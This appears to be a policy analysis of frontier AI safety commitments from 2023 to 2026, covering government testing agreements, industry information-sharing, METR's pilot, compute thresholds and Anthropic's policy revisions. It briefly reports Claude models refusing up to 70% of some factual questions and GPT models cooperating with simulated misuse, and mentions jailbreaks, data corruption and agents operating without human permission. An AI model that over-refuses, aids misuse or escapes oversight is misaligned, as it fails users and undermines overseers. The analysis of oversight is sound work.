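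Neither announcement required a company to act on a test result. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but a company could still release a model despite an unfavorable finding. Testers also depend on what a company lets them see. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* points out that testers find it very hard to rule out unforeseen dangerous abilities without knowing what is in a model's training data. Many of the evaluators the institute interviewed thought that current practices served companies better than they served regulators or the public.

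### Why the others signed later

The timing of Google's and Microsoft's agreements fits government pressure better than competition for reputation, which should have led them to follow OpenAI and Anthropic fairly quickly instead of after 20 months. Their agreements came a day after reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. The negotiations must have started earlier, so those reports can't have caused the agreements, though the companies may well have known what officials were considering. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

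Meta was not yet taking part in May, although Tom's Hardware wrote that month that every major American frontier developer now did. In June officials emailed Meta to press it to submit its models, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, which relays a *New York Times* report. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon. President Trump had already signed an order on 2 June creating a voluntary framework under which developers would offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

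Hersey (2025) offered another motive in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, which described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with testing bodies and connected the trend with efforts to hold off strict rules in Britain and America. That would be the bargain in Segerson and Miceli's model, in which companies accept a voluntary package when they think a law is likely enough.

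However, the government can also punish the companies whose models it tests. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Anthropic's testing agreement survived at least the first of these disputes, but a developer that expects similar treatment might prefer to show officials as little as it can.

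The center has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted four days as its director, after White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, reports that the center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear this will let politics or industry interests influence the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more money and attention.

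The terms of these agreements have become harder for the public to see. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models in July. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers can't use an unpublished text as a template, but the government can still carry terms from one company's agreement to the next because it is a party to all of them. This may be why testing agreements spread through officials and safety frameworks spread through imitation.

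### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

On 28 March 2025, 20 months after the Frontier Model Forum launched, its members signed an agreement on sharing information about risks. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to determine what they could share and what legal protections they needed. It had also held trial runs, such as helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

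The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, including who might be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act autonomously.

Only member companies receive the information. The Forum says its system keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law.

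Companies will probably find some of this information much easier to share than the rest. Suppose a developer discovers a trick that makes its model explain how to grow a pathogen. The same trick may work on a rival's model, and an attack using either model would hurt the whole industry's reputation, as the Bhopal disaster hurt careful chemical companies. Sharing the trick would do the developer little harm. But if the developer finds that a model still in training can design new toxins by itself, warning rivals would also reveal how far the developer has progressed.

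The first year's results are consistent with this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members shared all the kinds of information the agreement covers. Its specific examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None is a newly discovered dangerous capability, though the Forum would have reason to keep such a case quiet. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance for handling prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

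The Forum says the agreement "enables" companies to share, which suggests permission more than a duty. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The Forum hasn't published how much members shared or how quickly.

The group of participants had not grown much by mid-2026 either. In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers, but in June its executive director, Meserole (2026), still listed the same six members in testimony to Congress. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) had called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, so its own agreement had evidently not removed all the legal worries.

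According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a marketing blog post that relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese developers who train their own models on the outputs of American ones. If the report is accurate, these Forum members extended their cooperation first to a problem that threatened their revenue.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

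In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond exchanging information and ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models so the tests would work. They published their results that August.

Each company's report criticized the other's models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. Such findings warrant some caution because a company has a commercial interest in finding fault with its rival, but a rival also knows better than most outsiders where to look for problems.

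This kind of cooperation would have seemed unlikely two years earlier. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, mentions a 2023 survey of experts that found little support for having developers scrutinize one another. Testing released models made cooperation easier, because rivals could already use them as customers and neither company had to reveal an unreleased product. But the tests came too late to affect the decision to release the models.

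The exercise did not oblige either company to test the other's future models, and it created no arrangement that a third developer could join. The public learned much more from it than from the Forum's agreement, but it depended on both companies wanting to do it at the same time.

### METR's pilot and its terms of access

In February and March 2026, METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered each company as a whole, so METR could study unreleased models.

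METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the process:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).
2. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
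4. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a public report on all four, and sent them a draft a week before publication.

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report. This gave METR more independence than some earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for review and approval. METR made small corrections and additions after the companies saw the draft, but says it sent the draft to notify them, not to ask for permission.

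The companies kept considerable power in other ways. Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling anyone. If five companies had joined and one had left after reading a damning private report, readers would see a report on four companies and never learn about the fifth. Participants could also have their information removed or made anonymous, and METR flagged this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

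METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. These choices are understandable for an evaluator that relies on being invited back, but a regulator with a right of entry wouldn't face the same pressure.

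In the pilot, Meta gave METR access to internal models. Months later, US officials were still pressing Meta to sign an agreement with the government, so a general reluctance to let outsiders test its models can't fully explain the delay.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments. During the same period, it discussed findings from a separate red-teaming exercise started by a staff member at Anthropic. That exercise was an early version of the embedded evaluation that developers promised later that year.

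### Which exchanges look like collusion

Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on, even for the sake of safety. American courts treat agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal almost automatically, but usually judge exchanges of information case by case. The EU's treaty prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, although it exempts some that bring technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

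Technical warnings are the safest information for rival developers to exchange under antitrust law. In a 2014 statement about cybersecurity, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Threat information, such as a jailbreak or an attacker's internet address, differs from the prices, output and business plans that rivals could use to coordinate. Sharing planned release dates or training schedules is riskier, because a company that knows its rival won't release anything before autumn has less reason to hurry.

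A dangerous-capability result can warn other companies of a real danger and also give them a clue to a rival's progress. This helps make sense of why the Forum limits sharing to serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, since the limit makes it easier to argue that companies are sharing a result for safety.

An agreement to pause is legally much riskier than any of these exchanges, since the companies would be promising to stop making and selling something. Good intentions are a weak defence in the United States. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI developers could argue that their case is different because they would be responding to a specific test result, but they would risk liability if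 a court disagreed.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett made the most detailed early proposal for such a pause in September 2023, within days of ARC Evals' page on responsible scaling. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
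4. The developer finds out why the model failed and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

Suppose a half-trained model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks. Its developer would halt training and hold back the model and others like it. The developer would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research, so others couldn't quickly build the same thing. Rivals would then do the same with their own similar models.

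Unlike a general moratorium, this kind of pause begins only when a test finds dangerous capabilities, and it could end within weeks. But Alaga and Schuett leave two of the hardest questions open: how dangerous a result has to be, and which models count as similar. A developer that wants to keep going would dispute both. In the survey Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it is easier to agree with that statement when "sufficiently" is undefined.

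The paper describes four versions of the scheme. The antitrust risks in the table follow from the general rules above.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | The public puts pressure on it | Low, if each company decides alone |
| Collective agreement | It has agreed with other developers to pause | High |
| Single auditor | It has agreed to pause if any model the auditor tests fails | Lower for the exchange of information, uncertain for the pause |
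| Legal requirement | A law obliges it to | Low |

Alaga and Schuett suggest that using a third-party auditor could be "an elegant way" around some of the antitrust concerns. A single auditor would test several companies' models, and its contract with each company would let it tell the others if that company's model failed. The companies would not need to contact one another or see one another's detailed results.

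This deals with the exchange of information better than with the pause. If every developer signs a contract with the same auditor, knowing that its rivals have signed matching ones, a court might still see an agreement among competitors to restrict output. A law would remove most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the state rather than one another. The paper concludes that coordinated pausing is promising, but that developers would first have to overcome practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law.

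Since then, developers have adopted most of the parts that each can carry out alone, through the Seoul promises on testing, halting and safeguards. The Forum's agreement lets its members warn one another about dangerous capabilities, which covers the first half of step 3. Neither text includes a promise to pause when a rival's model fails a test. That promise carries the greatest antitrust risk, but without it, rivals can continue when one developer pauses.

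## 2023 to 2026: commitments about computing power

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, meaning specialized chips and the time to run them. Developers and governments have written compute into their agreements and rules to promise resources for safety research, to decide when to test a model, and to decide which developers a rule covers.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

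On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead research on how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. OpenAI promised this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The plan depended on compute because OpenAI wanted to build an AI system about as good as a human at this research and then run it at a vast scale.

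The promise was smaller than it sounded because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As an illustration, if that was 100 units and OpenAI went on to use 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the next four years, the pledged 20% would be 20 units out of 1,500, or 1.3%.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely rejected the team's requests for more compute between budgets. One source said nobody had explained how to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

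The sources were anonymous, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*.

Five U.S. senators then asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't, what percentage it was dedicating. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise (NDTV, 2024). Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI also told the senators that it had always meant the 20% to cover safety work across the company.

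The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. In it, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said many other teams would contribute. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it treated work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate. The promise is much easier to keep if that work counts too. *Fortune*'s reporting is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but it can't show that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because the four-year period doesn't end until July 2027.

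### Why outsiders can't check a share of compute

To check a promise like OpenAI's, an outsider needs to know how much compute was used for safety and the total it is a share of. Developers have commercial reasons to hide the total, since it would help rivals guess what they are training. The amount used for safety also depends on what counts as safety. For example, a developer with 1,000 units of compute might use 40 for work on controlling future systems and 160 for making its current products refuse dangerous requests. Its safety share would be 4% or 20%, depending on whether the second kind of work counts.

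*Fortune* learned about the shortfall only because insiders talked. Some of them feared losing their equity, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back the equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this term and was changing the paperwork. A pledge would be easier to check if it set an amount for each year, defined safety research, and let an auditor see the records of what ran on the company's chips.

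The main joint agreements that followed did not include the percentage. None of the eight White House commitments set aside a share of compute, and the Seoul signatories promised only to provide sufficient resources.

In 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, pledged money rather than computing power. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's safety practices from inside the company.

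A dollar amount is easier to check than a share of compute because it doesn't depend on a secret total, and companies already keep audited accounts. But expecting to invest is weaker than promising to, and somebody has to decide which spending counts as safety. A fixed sum is also a poor measure of priorities, since $200 million would be 20% of a $1 billion research budget but only 2% of a $10 billion one. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work directly, and either company could count those payments toward its total.

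### Testing after every fourfold increase

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months.

Effective compute adjusts for better training methods. Suppose a developer trains a new model with three times as many calculations as its last one, using methods that make each calculation four times as effective. The new model has 3 × 4 = 12 times the effective compute. A rule that required a test after every fourfold increase in calculations alone would not require one for this model.

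Anthropic proposed to estimate effective compute by tracking what its models could do, for instance how well they predicted text they had not seen. The estimate is the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to do as well.

The table shows what three possible intervals would require during this twelvefold increase.

| Interval | When tests fall due | Number of tests | Growth after the last test |
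| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 2, 4 and 8 times the starting level | 3 | 1.5 times |
| Fourfold | 4 times | 1 | 3 times |
| Sixfold | 6 times | 1 | 2 times |

If a test is due after every *k*-fold increase, the number of tests is the largest whole number *n* for which *kⁿ* is no more than 12. The sixfold rule leaves a smaller gap after the last test than the fourfold rule only because this model stops growing at 12. The longest possible gap between tests matters more for safety, and it is always *k*.

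Anthropic chose fourfold intervals to fit within a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 60 units, so the tests give a warning from 10 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below 10 units and finds nothing. It tests again just below 40, gets the warning, and still has room to stop before 60. With sixfold intervals, the second test would come just below 60, leaving almost no room. Anthropic suggested that it might switch to twofold intervals for more dangerous models, which would put the second test just below 20.

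The buffer works only if tests reveal most of what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could determine the true upper limit of a model's capabilities, and that a partly trained model may do worse on tests because it hasn't had all its fine-tuning (further training for particular uses). Models can also improve after training without a large increase in compute, when developers give them better tools. The three-month rule was meant to catch those improvements.

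A testing interval is specific enough to copy, but each company estimates its own effective compute, so two companies with the same fourfold rule might test at quite different points. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that risk governance should be "exportable", but a measure like this is hard to export. In its 2023 reply to the British government, Anthropic described testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". The Seoul commitments set no interval.

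### Which models are large enough to count

Governments mostly use compute to decide whom a rule covers. For this they count the calculations in a training run without adjusting for better methods, which makes the figure much easier to work out in advance. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Whether a law covers such a model depends on the jurisdiction, as the comparison in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* shows.

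| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for the strictest | Officials can add smaller models |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10²⁶, or 10²⁵ for fine-tuned models | Compute costs of $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Massachusetts S. 2630 (proposed) | 10²⁶ | Developer's annual revenue of $500 million |
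| Michigan HB 4668 (proposed) | None | Over $5 million in compute for one model, and over $100 million for all models in 12 months |

The example model would face the EU's strictest duties but fall below California's and New York's threshold. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes that in practice the California and New York laws would cover only those three.

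That conclusion may be too narrow, because Epoch's figures are outside estimates. The three models don't include Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities and alarmed officials. Either Mythos used less compute than the states' threshold, so the threshold misses it, or it used more and the list is incomplete.

The compute threshold spread from government to government before Anthropic used it in its 2026 proposal. CSIS traces the high American thresholds to Executive Order 14110, and says negotiators of the EU AI Act also used the order's figure as a benchmark. The threshold stayed in the state bills after the order was repealed, and California and New York made it law in 2025.

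A fixed threshold for computing power covers every developer that passes it, even years after the leaders do, unlike the relative scope clauses in the July 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad or too narrow over time. If every serious developer passes 10²⁶ operations without incident, the law may cover too many models. If better methods let a developer match a 10²⁶-operation model with a third of the compute, the new model falls below the American threshold. Measuring effective compute would account for those methods, but regulators would have to rely on the developer's own estimate.

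California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. An early version of New York's bill would have covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Legislators removed this provision, and CSIS suggests they recognized that other techniques could also produce small but powerful models.

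### Anthropic's June 2026 proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for regulating frontier developers, written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would therefore cover the example model of 3 × 10²⁵ operations if the model's developer earned $600 million a year from AI, but California's and New York's laws would not.

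These figures are good evidence that Anthropic drew on existing laws. The compute figure of 10²⁵ matches the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, the revenue figure of $500 million matches the test in California and New York, and Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. The revenue figure is weaker evidence of government influence than the compute figure, because Anthropic had helped pass both state laws and may have influenced their terms. According to CSIS, the same few companies and experts advised governments on both sides of the Atlantic.

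In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company now wanted more than the transparency laws it had supported in 2025. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. He thought Mythos had shown that the risks were real, and he compared the regulation he wanted to aircraft testing.

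Covered developers would have to:

- test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse;
- publish a safety framework, and a risk report at least every six months;
- give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and an unredacted copy of the risk report;
- maintain a security programme, which CSIS was surprised to find missing from an earlier Anthropic proposal;
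- report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

Compute determines which developers are covered, but not when they must report. Risk reports are due on a fixed schedule, and a developer would also have to publish separate documentation whenever it widely released a model that was materially more capable in one of the four risk areas. A regulator therefore would not have to measure effective compute.

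Officials would review the coverage criteria at least once a year. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants to eventually shift to thresholds based on capabilities. The proposal says only that such a threshold "may make sense" as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

Anthropic is also less definite about blocking dangerous models than about testing them, which it recommends outright. For blocking, it only suggests options. An agency might fine a developer, stop it from releasing further covered models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first.

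The proposal would benefit Anthropic by putting costs like its own on its rivals, just as a law requiring screening would benefit the gene synthesis companies that already screen. But it would also let officials act against Anthropic's own models, a power that no outsider had under the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy.

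## 2025 to early 2026: commitments missed, loosened and dropped

Between the Paris summit of February 2025 and the following spring, AI developers missed deadlines for some commitments, rewrote others to require less, and withdrew others altogether. Outsiders can still hold a company to a commitment after a missed deadline, because the text remains in place, but a rewritten commitment gives them a lower standard to apply.

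### Missed deadlines and a late safety report

Six of the original Seoul signatories still had no safety framework nine months after the February 2025 deadline, and xAI published the final version of its framework six months late.

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to judge than a company's failure to publish a framework. Google made the model public in March 2025 without a safety report, calling the release experimental, and published a short report some weeks later. A cross-party group of British parliamentarians then wrote an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

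Google has a reasonable defence based on the wording of the commitments. The Seoul signatories promised to report publicly on how they carried out the commitments but set no deadline for reporting on a new model. The White House commitments covered only "significant" public releases, and nobody had said whether an experimental release counted. The defence is weaker if reports are meant to let outsiders judge a model before many people use it, because calling a release experimental doesn't make the model any safer for the people already using it.

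### How missed rules became looser ones

Anthropic has been unusually open about missing its own commitments. In October 2024 it reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It also found that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and that the tests in one area had not been built around the policy's sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most.

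Anthropic then loosened the rules on timing and the buffer. It extended the three-month limit between tests to six months, because the shorter limit had pushed staff to test often rather than well. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with a general duty to estimate how a model's abilities would grow, since nobody could predict the right size for a buffer. Both reasons are plausible, because rushing a test can be worse than running it late, and Anthropic had written the original rules before anyone had tried to follow them.

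The next two revisions are harder to attribute to experience alone. Anthropic had originally promised to define its level 4 before training a level 3 model. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. In May it stopped requiring its level 3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It made this change in the same month that it activated its level 3 safeguards. It argued that the biological threats in question involved large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

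### The escape clause spreads

The first escape clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered only an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a broader clause replaced it in the policy's second version, in October 2024.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI added related terms in their 2025 revisions. Meta's promise to stop only a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe has a similar effect.

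| Policy | What a rival must do | Who decides | What the developer must disclose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Make progress that the developer considers unacceptably dangerous | The developer | Tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Develop AI so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Make its case in public as far as possible |
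| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Press the US government to regulate the risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, once it has confirmed the facts | Announce the change and share evidence that it is still more careful than the rival |
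| Meta, 2025 | Have a model that makes the same catastrophe possible | Meta | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the later ones. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, but they must remain stronger than the rival's, and OpenAI must judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's version does not require its safeguards to remain stronger than a rival's. In every version, the developer decides whether a rival's behavior justifies weakening its own safeguards, which gives it a conflict of interest.

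Anthropic's broader clause came first, which is consistent with other developers copying it. OpenAI's clause is also similar in substance, since both depend on a rival reaching a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards. But any developer could have taken the idea from METR's proposal, or realized independently that it didn't want to stop while a careless competitor carried on. A term that reduces what a company might have to do is easy to copy, and Anthropic's two closest rivals had comparable exceptions within about six months of its revision. By contrast, many firms still had no executive in charge of risk two years after Anthropic appointed one.

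### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

In its notes on the October 2024 revision, Anthropic still described its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such general promise.

It contains two narrower promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

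| Anthropic's situation when it has such a model, or soon will | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
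| A competitor is close behind or ahead, with weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
| It can't tell what its competitors have | To use its best judgement |

Anthropic therefore makes no promise about a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a pause would be most expensive. The two promises it makes depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and those companies have good commercial reasons to hide that evidence.

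Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies if it loses its lead, but the policy doesn't forbid a pause. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers asked for clearer wording. In version 3.4, from July, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover.

Version 3.0 also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, security good enough to stop theft by a well-equipped state is now only a recommendation to the industry. In an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from a high standard it could lower if rivals were careless, but now starts from a lower one it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They stress that Anthropic did not reduce any protection already in place.

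One new term adds a commitment. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay.

### What it offered instead

Anthropic replaced its general promise to stop with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Each report has to assess the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the report.

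The new policy lets Anthropic state publicly that a model is dangerous in absolute terms and release it anyway. The old policy was also flawed, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very burdensome duty, which gave the company a reason not to admit it.

Anthropic must have an outsider review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge it. For now, "highly capable" refers only to AI research, so a model that could help design new biological weapons but fell short of the AI research threshold would not trigger a compulsory review, however much the public report omitted. In April, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic reduced the staff guaranteed an unredacted report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because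 some of the information had become too sensitive. It has kept publishing the reports, including its *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not binding. One goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal is more specific than most voluntary commitments, and it's encouraging that Anthropic met it. But Anthropic chose the goal and the target date, ran the comparison and judged the result.

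### Did the others follow?

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic explained the change partly by reviewing what its first policy had achieved. It said the policy had led its staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost to the company. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, that some companies had built similar filters, and that governments had started to require such frameworks by law.

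Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly hadn't happened. The US government was more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. Some of the protections Anthropic had in mind for its higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, isn't currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

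By Williams and Freund's count, eleven other companies had published frameworks of the same general type as Anthropic's, so it is only half right to describe Anthropic as a first mover that nobody followed. But those companies had given Anthropic little reason to think that they would actually stop.

In the assurance game described at the start, a developer should keep a costly promise if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will keep one too. Having several rivals makes this much harder. Suppose a single careless company is enough to spoil the benefit for everyone. If each rival will keep its promise with probability *r*, independently of the others, and there are *n* rivals, the chance that all of them do is *rⁿ*, and the condition becomes

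*rⁿ* > 2/3.

With one rival, *r* has to be above 67%. With five, the threshold rises to 92%, and with eleven, to 96%. A developer that is 90% sure each of five rivals will keep its promise is only 59% sure that all five will, so it breaks its own. The calculation assumes that rivals decide independently, but companies watch one another, and a rival far behind the frontier may not matter much. Still, the result is similar to Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

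The escape clauses probably made developers less confident in each other's commitments. By 2025 each leading developer could read in its rivals' policies that they might relax their safeguards if another developer did. Anthropic had broadened its own clause first, so it may have helped create the doubt about others that it later gave as a reason for withdrawing. There is no direct evidence, though, that anyone at Anthropic reasoned from those clauses.

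Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while rivals continued without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". It acted on a forecast about its rivals rather than on a broken promise. This fits the model, in which only expectations matter, but it makes Anthropic's reason hard to check.

The other complication is that Anthropic might be in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would do better to keep developing AI regardless of what its rivals did. Its promise to delay if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards is some evidence against this, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would not want to keep such a promise. It could still make the promise at little risk, though, if it expected the condition never to be met.

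### Commercial pressure

Duffy and Eadicicco reported for CNN in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Anthropic was loosening its central safety principle in response to competition. Anthropic would acknowledge the competition but dispute the motive. Its executive Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*.

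It is very hard to separate these motives from outside, because both give a company reason to keep going. If it falls behind, it loses revenue and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic's choices do suggest that expense mattered. It kept the protections it could already afford and turned the ones that might be ruinous into recommendations, as the chemical and gene synthesis cases would lead us to expect. But a company that cared only about safety and believed Anthropic's argument might have drawn the line in the same place.

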